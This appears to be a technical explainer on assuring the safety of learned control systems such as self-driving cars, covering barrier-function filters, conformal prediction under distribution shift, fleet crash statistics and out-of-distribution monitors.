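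A safety filter does its checking while the system runs. One common kind uses a barrier function, h, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter allows an action only if its model predicts that

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The nearer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. A system that starts in a safe state therefore stays in one, provided the model is accurate and an allowed action always exists. If the learned controller proposes an action that fails the check, the filter substitutes the closest one that passes. Nobody has to verify the learned controller itself, which is the main attraction of the method.

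For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, a suitable barrier function is

h = d − v² / (2μg)

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, μ the friction coefficient between tyres and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. The last term is the distance the car needs to stop under full braking, so h is the distance to spare. Putting h into the condition above gives the least braking the filter will accept:

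braking ≥ μg · (1 − αh / v)

The filter requires a value for d, which may come from a learned detector. If the detector's error never exceeds 2 metres, the filter can subtract 2 metres from every estimate. At 20 metres per second, a speed error of 0.5 metres per second requires another 1.5 metres of margin.

These corrections work only if the error bound holds for every image the car may encounter, including unfamiliar ones. A detector that misses the obstacle gives no distance estimate, so a fixed margin cannot compensate. A bound that holds with a stated probability is easier to obtain from data, but it makes the filter's guarantee probabilistic too.

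### A valid proof on a slippery road

Suppose the engineers assume a friction coefficient of 0.7, typical of a good dry road, and the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. The stopping distance is 20² / (2 × 0.7 × 9.81), or about 29 metres. On packed snow with a coefficient of 0.3, it is about 68 metres.

A filter that intervenes only at the last moment starts full braking 29 metres from the obstacle. On the snow, the car is still moving at about 15 metres per second when it hits. A filter with α = 0.5 per second intervenes 69 metres away, which would be just enough distance to stop if it braked fully at once. But it is designed for a grip of 0.7, so it brakes gently at first. By the time it commands more braking than the snow allows, the car is about 43 metres from the obstacle and needs 53 to stop, so it hits at about 8 metres per second.

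As with the steering controller on ice, the proof is valid in both cases, but it requires a friction coefficient of at least 0.7, and the coefficient on the snow is lower. The hazard came from the wrong friction value in the road model and would exist even if the detector measured the distance perfectly.

### Which assumptions researchers state

The survey by Li and colleagues also shows how often researchers write such conditions down. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. Of these papers, 43 were about verification, 36 about control and 25 about assurance during operation.

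They coded the papers in three steps. First, they marked each guarantee, the assumptions behind it and any statement of what happens if an assumption fails. They looked for phrases such as "provided that" as well as the word "assume", and left out statements too vague to be false, such as a claim that the environment behaves reasonably. Second, they gave each assumption one or more of 14 tags and each guarantee one or more of 9. They also recorded the kind of mathematical language each assumption would need. Third, they grouped the assumption tags into four categories. To check for consistency, they had 10% to 20% of the material coded twice.

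Because one assumption can have several tags, the 423 assumptions produced 637 tags:

| Category | Examples | Share of tags |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | Form and accuracy of the model, properties of neural networks | 53.8% |
| External constraints | Other road users, human behaviour, faults, simulators | 19.0% |
| Physical | Starting state, timing, limits of the actuators | 18.7% |
| Interface and estimation | Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

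Within modelling, the form of the model accounted for 35.5% of all tags, its accuracy for 14.3%, and the structure and behaviour of neural networks for about 4%. Safety was the most common guarantee, with 27% of the guarantee tags, but perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions supporting safety than of those supporting feasibility or performance. When researchers stated an assumption about a network, it was typically a property fixed in training, such as a limit on how fast the output can change with the input.

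One safety proof in the survey explicitly assumes that at most k measurements are missing from any window of m. An engineer can check this on a real vehicle by counting missing measurements. Li and colleagues ask for more assumptions to be stated this way, including limits on sensor noise and delay and minimum detection rates for objects that matter to safety. They also found that many safety guarantees hold only from particular starting states, which a reader could easily overlook.

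The low shares are suggestive, but they don't measure how many papers left out an assumption they needed to state. A paper about a controller with no camera and no neural network has no reason to mention either. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they may have counted some assumptions about perception and networks under their broad tag for the form of the model, and that page limits may explain some omissions. Their search probably also under-represents studies of perception and of systems in use. The survey covers published research, and companies may document their assumptions better or worse.

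### Larger sets and distributionally robust control

The filter in the braking example could assume less about friction. If it allowed for any friction coefficient down to 0.3, its guarantee would hold on the packed snow. But at 20 metres per second the car would then keep 68 metres clear of obstacles even on a dry road, where 29 would be enough, and other drivers would pull into the gap. Allowing for ice, at 0.1, would require about 204 metres. Verification has a similar trade-off. When Giraud and colleagues narrowed the load ranges, the proven violations shrank, and they almost disappeared for the networks that predict generator settings.

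Distributionally robust control is a more refined reply. Its guarantee covers every probability distribution within a certain distance of an expected one, so the designers do not have to know the true distribution. Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan (2025), in *L1-DRAC*, developed a controller that keeps the real system's distribution of states, P_t, close to the distribution P*_t predicted by the model:

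W(P_t, P*_t) < ρ at every time t

W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far, on a suitable average, probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If every possible position of a car is 0.3 metres further left than predicted, the distance is 0.3 metres.

The controller repeatedly predicts the next state and compares it with the measured one. It uses the difference to estimate the forces missing from the model, smooths the estimate and applies a control action to oppose them. It does not learn from data and needs no samples of the true distribution. Engineers can calculate the radius ρ in advance, then choose the smoothing and the sampling rate to achieve it.

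The method has eight assumptions of its own. The unknown forces may grow with the state, but only within known limits. The modelled system must already be stable, and any disturbance that the controls cannot counteract directly must be small compared with that stability. The controller must also receive the actual state at each moment, so the theory does not cover perception errors. The equations treat the effect of each control action as known and include no limit on tyre grip. A controller can compensate for a headwind or an error in the vehicle's mass within these assumptions, but on snow it would command braking force that the road cannot supply.

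Hakobyan, Nazarians and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control*, combined this controller with a planner that avoids moving obstacles. The planner limits the probability of a collision to β for every distribution within a radius ρ of the expected one. This ρ adds the uncertainty about the obstacles to the uncertainty about the vehicle. In the simplest version of their formula, the typical clearance in the closest β of cases (the root of the mean square) must be at least

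ρ / √β

With β = 5%, this is about 4.5 times the radius, and with β = 1% it is 10 times. An uncertainty of half a metre therefore requires a clearance of about 2.2 metres at β = 5% and 5 metres at β = 1%, which could leave a car unable to move in a narrow street.

They tested the combination in simulation on four paths, with 100 runs each and β = 5%. A run failed if the vehicle collided, the planner found no acceptable plan or the simulation became unstable. With the same planner and an ordinary controller, 8% to 86% of runs failed, depending on the path. With the adaptive controller, none failed on three paths and 1% failed on the fourth. Its tracking cost was 7% to 20% higher than for a system that matched its model exactly, a modest increase.

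However, the researchers started from the value the theory gave for the radii and then adjusted it to balance caution against performance. If the adjustment took a radius below that value, the theorem does not cover those runs. Even with the full radius, the guarantee applies only when the planner updates its plan, and only if it finds an acceptable one. The guarantee also assumes that obstacles do not react to the vehicle, which is false for most human drivers.

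The underlying method, L1 adaptive control, has corrected for unknown forces in flights of a NASA scale-model aircraft and a Learjet, but those flights did not test the distributional guarantee. To rely on that guarantee in a car, engineers would still have to show that the assumed limits on the unknown forces hold on the roads where the car will drive.

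## Statistical guarantees when the data change

A worst-case proof requires a stated limit on every load, disturbance and measurement error. Conformal prediction instead calculates an error margin from held-out data. It works with any model, though an inaccurate model gets a wide margin. The guarantee is that errors will stay within the margin with a chosen probability, and it holds only if the new and held-out data are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order.

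### How split conformal prediction sets a margin

In split conformal prediction, the simplest version, engineers set aside n cases as a calibration set and train the model f on the rest. They then run the model on each calibration case and give the result a score, which is higher the worse the prediction was. For a load forecaster, the score can be the absolute error:

s_i = |y_i − f(x_i)|

Next they choose α, the share of misses they will accept, sort the scores from smallest to largest and calculate

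k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The k-th smallest score is the margin q. For a new input x, the method predicts that the correct output lies between f(x) − q and f(x) + q.

With 99 calibration days and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 400 MW, the margin is ±400 MW, and the next day's load has at least a 90% probability of falling within it. With only 8 calibration days, k would be 9, but there is no ninth error, so no finite margin would have a 90% guarantee.

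The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. If the cases are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1 among all the scores, leaving ties aside. The new case falls inside the margin when its rank is k or lower, so

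P(inside the margin) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

The derivation in *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that exchangeability enters at only one step, where it makes all ranks of the new error equally likely. That step fails if a cold spell makes tomorrow's error likely to be among the largest. Load forecasts often violate exchangeability even in normal times, because a bad forecast today makes a bad one tomorrow more likely.

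The 90% is also an average, partly over the calibration sets that the engineers might have drawn. For a single set, the true coverage (the share of new cases inside the margin) typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points if the set has 99 days, and by about 1 point if it has 999.

The 90% is also an average over inputs. For example, a system that predicts the positions of other cars might have a margin that covers 92% of cases in clear weather and 52% in fog. If 5% of the calibration cases are foggy and the rest are clear, overall coverage is the promised 90%. Engineers can't tell from the guarantee that the margin fails in almost half of foggy cases.

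### How much coverage a shift can remove

If fog rises from 5% to 30% of cases, coverage in this example falls from 90% to 80%. A general bound on the loss uses the total variation distance d, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

d = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

Here P is the calibration distribution and Q the operating distribution. The distance is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. "The correct output lies inside the margin" is one such event. It has a probability of at least 1 − α under P, so under Q its probability is at least

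1 − α − d

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) starts from this bound. With a 95% guarantee and d = 0.1, the bound allows coverage to fall to 85%, and some shifts nearly reach that limit. For example, if a new kind of day replaces one day in ten at random and the forecast always misses on the new days, coverage is 0.9 × 95%, or 85.5%. Many shifts lower coverage by less than the bound allows. In the fog example, d is 0.25 and the bound allows coverage to fall to 65%, but it falls only to 80%.

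To use the bound, engineers need a value for d, which they are very unlikely to get for images. Two collections of camera images will almost never share an image, so comparing them directly makes the distributions appear not to overlap. A better estimate would require the probability density of each possible image, a function of millions of numbers. Even the true distance may be useless. If a new camera makes every image very slightly brighter, d could be close to 1 even though the detector performs as before. Trajectories pose similar problems. Five seconds of one car's movement, recorded eight times a second in two coordinates, is already 80 numbers, and traffic involves several cars.

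The scores are much easier to compare, since each is a single number. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that the distributions of the scores are never further apart than those of the underlying data. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) uses an even smaller distance, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution curves. In one of its examples, an earlier total-variation bound allows coverage to fall by 2, though a probability can fall by at most 1. The new bound still yields an interval with 90% coverage in large samples.

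But computing a score requires knowing the correct output. A grid operator learns the actual load within a day, whereas nobody labels a driverless taxi's images as it drives. Engineers who have a thousand labelled cases from the new conditions can simply recalibrate on those.

### Reweighting, robust margins and continual adjustment

Reweighting is a repair for covariate shift. Each calibration score receives a weight equal to the likelihood ratio

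w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

which is how much more common the input x is in operation than it was in calibration. The margin is then the score below which a share 1 − α of the total weight lies, with the new case's own weight included as if its score were infinite.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 calibration images are foggy and the share of fog in operation rises from 1% to 10%. Each foggy image gets a weight of 10 and each clear one a weight of 0.91. The method restores the guarantee if the ratio is right and the correct output for each input has not changed, so it does not help after a concept shift, such as the one rooftop solar panels cause. The ten foggy images carry a tenth of the total weight, so the margin may depend on a few of their scores. If the calibration set has no fog at all, the ratio is infinite and no finite margin can restore the guarantee.

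*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) handles gradual drift with weights that engineers fix in advance, for example by giving last week's errors more weight than last year's. The method needs no likelihood ratio, but coverage may still fall short. A bound on the shortfall depends on the weighted distances between the old cases and the new one. It is small only if the heavily weighted cases resemble the new one, which engineers usually have to assume.

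A robust margin covers every shift up to a chosen size. If the total variation distance between the score distributions is at most ρ, engineers can use the quantile at 1 − α + ρ instead of 1 − α, apart from a small correction for sample size. For 90% coverage and ρ = 0.05, they would use the 95th percentile of the errors. Once ρ exceeds α, no finite margin is enough, because the shift could make errors arbitrarily large in more than a fraction α of cases. In the earlier example, with a 95% guarantee and d = 0.1, widening the margin cannot restore the 95% guarantee.

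Engineers can instead assume that the shift makes each error at most ε larger, and add ε to the margin. This assumption is often more realistic for gradual changes, but they still have to justify ε. Too large a value makes the system overcautious, as too wide a friction range does in the braking example.

Adaptive conformal inference does not assume any limit on the shift. It adjusts the target miss rate after every prediction:

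α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − e_t)

Here e_t is 1 if the last prediction missed and 0 if it did not, and γ sets how fast α_t adjusts. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α_t by 0.009, which widens the next margin, and a hit raises it by 0.001. Over T predictions, the average miss rate differs from α by less than 1/(γT), no matter how the data change. For hourly load forecasts with these settings, the average miss rate is within one percentage point of α after 10,000 hours, or about 14 months.

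All the misses could still occur in the same cold week. When the forecasts turn bad, the rule can miss up to 12 times in a row before it sets an infinite margin, and on a grid those may be the 12 hours when misses do the most harm. A forecaster could even satisfy the guarantee by setting an infinite margin on nine days out of ten and one that is too small on the tenth. The method also needs the correct output soon after each prediction. This is easy to get when a planner predicts where another car will be in two seconds, but usually impossible when a detector classifies an object that the car then drives past.

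### Planning among vehicles that change their behaviour

A guarantee that holds only on average over time is a poor basis for avoiding a collision on a particular drive. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) aim for a guarantee that covers each drive in full. They assume that traffic changes with something the car can measure, such as traffic density or visibility, and train a generative model to produce realistic prediction errors for each value of that quantity. While driving, the car measures the quantity, generates several hundred matching errors and calculates its safety margin from them instead of from an old dataset. A robust correction allows for the difference between generated and real errors.

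The score is the largest rescaled error over all vehicles, moments and prediction horizons, so a single margin covers the whole drive. Separate 90% margins for ten moments would give a much weaker guarantee, because each could miss on 10% of drives, and if no two missed on the same drive, every drive would have a miss.

The researchers simulated a car passing two other vehicles in a two-lane corridor. The other vehicles kept to their lanes in the original calibration data, but in ten test environments they headed for the middle of the corridor or beyond it. The car measured their average sideways speed to tell how far conditions had shifted. The generative model learned from data from only five of the ten test environments.

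The target was 90% coverage. When the car planned only once, at the start, margins from the original data led to frequent violations of the safety distance, and margins from generated data without the robust correction led to some. Replanning at every step reduced collisions even where the margins failed. Both versions with the robust correction met the target in all ten environments, with almost no safety violations.

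The result depends on knowing how large the remaining shift can be, which Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge is impossible without prior knowledge. One robust version estimated the size of this shift from test data. The other used a formula, which also needs some errors recorded under the new conditions or similar ones. Four of the five unseen environments lay between environments the model had trained on, so the experiment mostly tested interpolation. The method would fail on a kind of traffic that the chosen quantity does not reflect.

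The calculation took up to half a second per step, within the researchers' limit of one second but four times as long as a time step in the simulation. They leave for future work the case in which other vehicles react to the car's plan.

### Certifying a safety filter on sampled trajectories

*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) applies conformal prediction to a learned safety filter for a car. For each state, the filter estimates the smallest safety margin the car would have if a learned backup controller took over and kept control. It lets the ordinary controller drive while the estimate is positive and switches to the backup otherwise.

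The filter's estimate of the margin may be too optimistic. To correct it, the researchers ran the backup controller from 10,000 sampled states, measured how far the filter had overestimated the actual margin in each, and used the conformal quantile of these errors as the correction. The calibrated filter switches to the backup controller when the estimate minus the correction reaches zero, so a larger correction makes it intervene earlier.

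The test used a simulated overtaking manoeuvre with an oncoming car. The ordinary controller did not try to avoid other vehicles, and it collided or left the road in 46% of 50 trials. With α = 0.06, five filters trained from different random starting points reduced this failure rate to 8%, 22%, 2%, 4% and 6%. Using whichever filter had the highest corrected estimate at each step gave a rate of 4%, or 2 failures in 50. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for that result is about 0.5% to 14%, so most of the differences between the filters may be chance.

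The filter with 22% also had the largest correction. The researchers attribute this to the filter switching to the backup controller too early, in states far from danger where that controller had little training. The correction itself therefore caused a distribution shift. It also undermined the conformal guarantee, because the calibration states came from drives with the uncorrected filter.

Tabbara and colleagues therefore added a second stage, which tests the finished system on complete drives. They draw N starting states from the distribution expected in operation, run each drive to its end and count the k drives that fail. The probability that the next drive will be safe is then at least

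(N − k) / (N + 1)

For 2 failures in 50 drives, this gives 48/51, or 94%, which is again an average over possible samples. To be 95% confident in a claim based on one particular sample of this size, engineers could claim only about 88%.

These drives use the final filter, so the data already include the shift that the filter causes. The certificate still holds only if the starting states and the other cars' behaviour match those in operation. In this study, both came from a simulator in which the other two cars held constant speeds. Even 1,000 drives without a failure would support a claim of only 99.9%, which allows one failure in every thousand overtakes.

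### How many miles would demonstrate safety

The same reasoning applies to miles on real roads. If a fleet has λ fatalities per mile and the fatalities are independent, the probability of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). To reject the rate λ with 95% confidence, that probability has to be at most 5%. This requires λn to be at least ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

n = 3 / λ

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research institute RAND, uses the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (three divided by that rate) without a fatality. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating a fatality rate of that size to within 20% would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Injuries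 are common enough that a few million miles without one would show that the fleet's injury rate is no higher than the US rate.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release. Companies have instead put small fleets into service and used their record to justify larger ones. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) calls this "confidence bootstrapping" and refers to a method for limiting the risk during this process, since the early claims may be wrong.

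The calculation treats every mile as a draw from the same distribution. If the fleet moves to a snowy city or receives new software, engineers need a reason to believe that the old miles still indicate how safe it is. Splitting the record by driving condition makes the shortage of data worse. If fog accounts for 1% of driving, 275 million miles include only 2.75 million in fog, a hundredth of what the same test would require for fog alone.

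### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has now driven almost as far as Kalra and Paddock's figure. Its regularly updated data page, *Safety Impact*, covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The page compares Waymo's crashes with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance. The estimate is based on police records from the same areas, adjusted for where Waymo drives within each area. The page counts crashes regardless of fault.

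The crash counts below follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The 95% confidence intervals are exact Poisson intervals computed from those counts, assuming the human crash rate is known.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
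| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. The main uncertainty is whether the comparison is fair. Many minor crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raised the injury figure for human drivers on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.

Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general, and 90% lower than for drivers of recent models with modern driver assistance.

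Waymo does not report deaths separately because, it says, it has driven too few miles. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even zero deaths over that distance would fall just short of statistical significance.

The comparison covers surface streets but not freeways, where the construction-zone incidents that led to Waymo's recalls occurred. None of the five areas gets much snow. Waymo adjusts for location but not for time of day, and it pools results from all its software versions. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also note that the vehicles drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The results are strong evidence about average driving in these places, but they may not apply elsewhere.

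The benefit also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 expected for human drivers. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, 48% fewer than the expected 169. Rear-end crashes therefore make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of those expected for human drivers, even though Waymo has fewer of them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all companies that report to NHTSA, and cautions that such a comparison cannot show how often crashes occur.

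### How a change in the mix of conditions changes the average

A fleet's average failure rate can rise without any change to its software, like the error rate of the invented pedestrian detector that moved to night-time deliveries. Suppose a vehicle fails once in a million miles in clear weather and once in 10,000 miles in fog. If 1% of its miles are foggy, the overall failure rate per million miles is

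0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99

If the fleet expands to a foggier coast and the share rises to 10%, the rate becomes

0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 100 = 10.9

The vehicle now fails about 5.5 times as often. Fog already accounted for half the failures when it made up only 1% of the miles. A company could halve its average failure rate by driving only on clear days, without making its vehicles any better in fog.

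The total variation distance between the two mixes of weather is only 0.09, so the bound allows the failure rate to rise by 9 percentage points. That might be tolerable for a guarantee of 90%, but it makes the bound worthless for a failure rate of two in a million. Conformal margins are therefore better suited to routine prediction errors than to rare accidents.

The example also shows how a fleet can have a good average record and still fail repeatedly in a rare situation. If a certain arrangement of cones appeared once in 100,000 miles, and vehicles drove into the closed lane in 1% of those encounters, the fleet would make this error about 27 times over 271 million miles. If one in ten of those incidents injured somebody, they would add about 3 crashes to the 183 in the table, and the reduction in injuries would still be 82%.

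The 11 freeway incidents in Waymo's November recall caused no reported collisions, so a count of injury crashes would have missed them even if it had included freeways. Waymo's low injury rate on city streets is therefore compatible with its repeated entries into closed lanes, and California had grounds to bar it from freeways regardless of that rate.

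## Detecting unfamiliar inputs during operation

Engineers cannot list every condition a machine will meet, so many systems include a run-time monitor. This software checks inputs, outputs or the system's state during operation and raises an alarm if a check fails. A common type looks for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike the training data. It usually has to detect them without knowing the correct output.

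### What the detectors compute

Most detectors reduce an input to one score and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. They differ in what the score measures.

The score that takes the least computation is the network's own confidence. A classifier gives each class a probability, and the detector flags an image if the highest probability is below, say, 70%. Networks often give high probabilities to images unlike any in their training data, so the detector can miss them. Even so, this score did best overall in one comparison that Hodge and colleagues describe, although no score was best for every dataset and model.

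A second family of detectors uses a network's features, the list of numbers its inner layers compute from an image. These detectors measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images.

Reconstruction methods use an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and rebuild it. An autoencoder trained only on familiar images tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so the difference between the original and the copy can serve as the score. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) used a version that takes account of a component's output as well as its input.

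An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same data. Their outputs usually agree on familiar inputs, so disagreement suggests an unfamiliar one. Running several networks multiplies the computation, and they can all make the same mistake. Hodge and colleagues consider ensembles adequate for testing before release and for less critical systems, but not for most safety-critical uses during operation.

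Conformal anomaly detection can use any of these scores. It computes a p-value by comparing a new input's score with the scores of held-out familiar data, and may combine the p-values over a window of several inputs.

None of the scores directly measures whether an input is unfamiliar. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that confidence-based detectors measure uncertainty instead, and feature-based detectors measure distance between features. A confidence-based detector can flag a dim shape that could be a person or a post, even if the training data include many such shapes. A feature-based detector can miss a new kind of vehicle because its features resemble those of a familiar one. The researchers found that larger models, more data and training on examples of outliers did not remove this mismatch.

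Detectors that examine inputs one at a time also miss some shifts. For example, a load forecaster's inputs can look familiar even after rooftop solar panels have reduced demand. Tests on a large batch of recent inputs can reveal a change in how often conditions occur, but detecting concept shift, as in the solar example, generally requires the correct outputs.

Other monitors check whether the outputs make sense. Dario and colleagues describe one that looks for objects with implausible sizes or positions, labels that keep changing and objects that suddenly disappear. The Uber car's software changed its classification of Elaine Herzberg several times in the five seconds before it hit her, a pattern such a monitor could flag.

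### A detector for emergency braking

*Memory-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Statistical Guarantees* (Yang, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector for a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. One network uses a camera image to estimate the distance to the obstacle ahead, and a learned controller operates the brakes. All the training drives took place by day in dry weather or light rain, and the obstacle was always a car.

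An algorithm selected 141 representative images, which the researchers call memories, from a training set of about 2,000. Every training image had to be within a set distance of at least one memory. The distance comes from the structural similarity index, which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches in two images.

During a drive, the detector measures how far each new frame is from its nearest memory. It then compares this distance with those of 1,000 calibration images from other familiar drives:

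p = (number of calibration images at least as far from a memory + 1) / 1,001

A frame farther away than all 1,000 has a p-value of 1/1,001. The detector takes the harmonic mean of the p-values of the last six frames, which cover 0.3 seconds:

p_window = 6 / (1/p_1 + 1/p_2 + … + 1/p_6)

The detector raises an alarm if p_window is below a critical value. For a false alarm rate ε of 1%, the critical value is slightly below 0.01. If five frames have a p-value of 0.5 and the sixth has 1/1,001, p_window is 0.006, so a single very unusual frame can trigger an alarm.

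Successive frames look alike, so their p-values are not independent. The detector combines them using the harmonic mean because it does not require independence, unlike the method in some earlier detectors. The chance of an alarm on a familiar window is at most ε if each frame comes from the same distribution as the calibration images.

Even with an ε of 1%, this guarantee allows an average of 720 false alarms an hour at 20 frames per second, because each hour contains 72,000 overlapping windows. Many of these alarms would come in clusters. The guarantee also does not limit how many unfamiliar windows the detector misses.

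In the tests, a drive counted as flagged if it triggered at least one alarm. The researchers compared their detector with two that use autoencoders, one using reconstruction error and the other using the autoencoder's compressed version of the image.

| Test drives | Memories | Reconstruction error | Compressed image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 familiar drives | 0 flagged | 2 flagged | 0 flagged |
| 74 in heavy rain | 74 | 74 | 0 |
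| 27 at night | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| 27 in fog | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| 27 in snow | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| 27 with a bicycle ahead | 27 | 27 | 0 |

An alarm could be useful in cases like the bicycle drives, because the distance network had been trained only with cars ahead. In the researchers' example, the network misjudged the distance to the bicycle, and the car hit the bicycle. The detector took an average of 19 milliseconds per frame, within the 50 milliseconds between frames, while the reconstruction method took 56.

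However, the heavy-rain drives were easy cases, because the rain went above 20 on the simulator's scale, at least twice the highest level in training. They are weak evidence of how well the detector handles rain only slightly heavier than in training. With only 26 familiar drives, the absence of false alarms also does not rule out a false-alarm rate of several per cent.

A harder test used recordings from a real one-tenth-scale car with a lidar-based controller trained in simulation. Reflective walls caused missing lidar measurements, which made it seem there was no obstacle. With the researchers' preferred settings, the detector raised an alarm before 75% of the crashes, about 14 time steps ahead on average, and 18% of its crash predictions were false. A more sensitive setting predicted 91% of the crashes, but 41% of its predictions were false. The two autoencoder detectors predicted 86%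 and 98% of the crashes, but more than three quarters of their predictions were false.

### Detecting a change in prediction errors

Some later detectors monitor a component's errors instead of its inputs. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) does this for software that predicts where other road users will go. The car can measure each prediction error once those road users have moved, and the detector looks for a change in the distribution of these errors. It allows for ordinary errors that alternate between two modes, so a normal switch between them is less likely to cause a false alarm.

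*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) develops this approach further. Engineers choose an acceptable average time between false alarms, and the method aims for the shortest detection delay within that limit. A target of one false alarm in ten hours, for example, is easier to judge than a rate of 1% per window. But allowing fewer false alarms lengthens the delay, and the component has to make some unusual errors before the monitor can respond. The method is also of little use for a pedestrian detector, because the car does not learn afterwards which pedestrians it missed.

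### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar frames and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, and 1 frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Of 100,000 frames, 100 are unfamiliar and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 familiar frames, or 4,995. The share of alarms that are right, called precision, is therefore

95 / (95 + 4,995) = 1.9%

At 20 frames per second, the detector would raise about one false alarm every second. For half its alarms to be correct, it would have to flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 familiar frames while detecting 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

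Real detectors can be much worse than this hypothetical one. *TRIM* (2026) monitors activity inside a 3D object-detection network, combining data from several frames. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) looks for anomalies in data from automated vehicles. The last column of the table below applies their published rates to the same hypothetical drive, in which 1 in 1,000 cases is one the monitor should catch. The table does not rank the two methods, because the studies used different data and looked for different things.

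| Monitor | Cases caught | False alarm rate | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 95% | 5% | 1.9% |
| *Online Monitoring Framework*, strict setting | 23.4% | 1% | 2.3% |
| *Online Monitoring Framework*, looser setting | 52.9% | 5% | 1.0% |
| *TRIM*, moderate setting | 50% | 23.9% | 0.2% |
| *TRIM*, sensitive setting | 95% | 75.9% | 0.1% |

Waiting for several alarms in a row may not prevent many false alarms, because whatever causes one in a single frame, such as a reflection from a wet road, is usually still there in the next. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur in only about 1 in 8,000 familiar sequences. In *TRIM*, using eight frames instead of one reduced the false alarm rate only from 83% to 77% at the setting that caught 95% of cases.

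People also raise many false alarms when unsafe events are rare. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested monitors that check whether a driving model's written reasoning matches its planned path. Only 9 of the 100 test cases were unsafe. Even when humans judged the mismatches, only 27% of the cases they flagged were unsafe, partly because many mismatches were harmless.

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, rises when unfamiliar inputs become more common. If the car enters a fog bank and 1 frame in 10 is unfamiliar, 68% of the hypothetical detector's alarms are correct. A cluster of alarms is therefore better evidence of a shift than a single alarm, but a rare object may be in view for too few frames to produce a cluster.

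### What no detector can learn from familiar data alone

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that no method can learn to detect every kind of unfamiliar input without assumptions about the familiar and unfamiliar data. In their setting, a method is trained only on familiar data and must then separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. It counts as learning only if, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration, its error approaches the lowest achievable error as the training data grow.

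One obstacle is overlap between the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If an image could come from either, the image alone is not enough to determine its source, and the right decision depends on unfamiliar data that the method has never seen.

A detector can fail to learn which inputs are unfamiliar even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Suppose all the training images have a fog density of 10%, 20% or 30%, and the car then meets fog of 25%. If the familiar conditions include every density up to 30%, then 25% is familiar and was just never recorded. If they include only those three densities, 25% is unfamiliar. The training images are the same in both cases, so they don't determine which answer is correct. More data would help settle this example, but the same ambiguity can recur at ever smaller differences in density.

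*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), the extended version of the proof, concludes that engineers should not expect one detector to work everywhere. It also shows that detection is learnable in some realistic cases, such as when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style.

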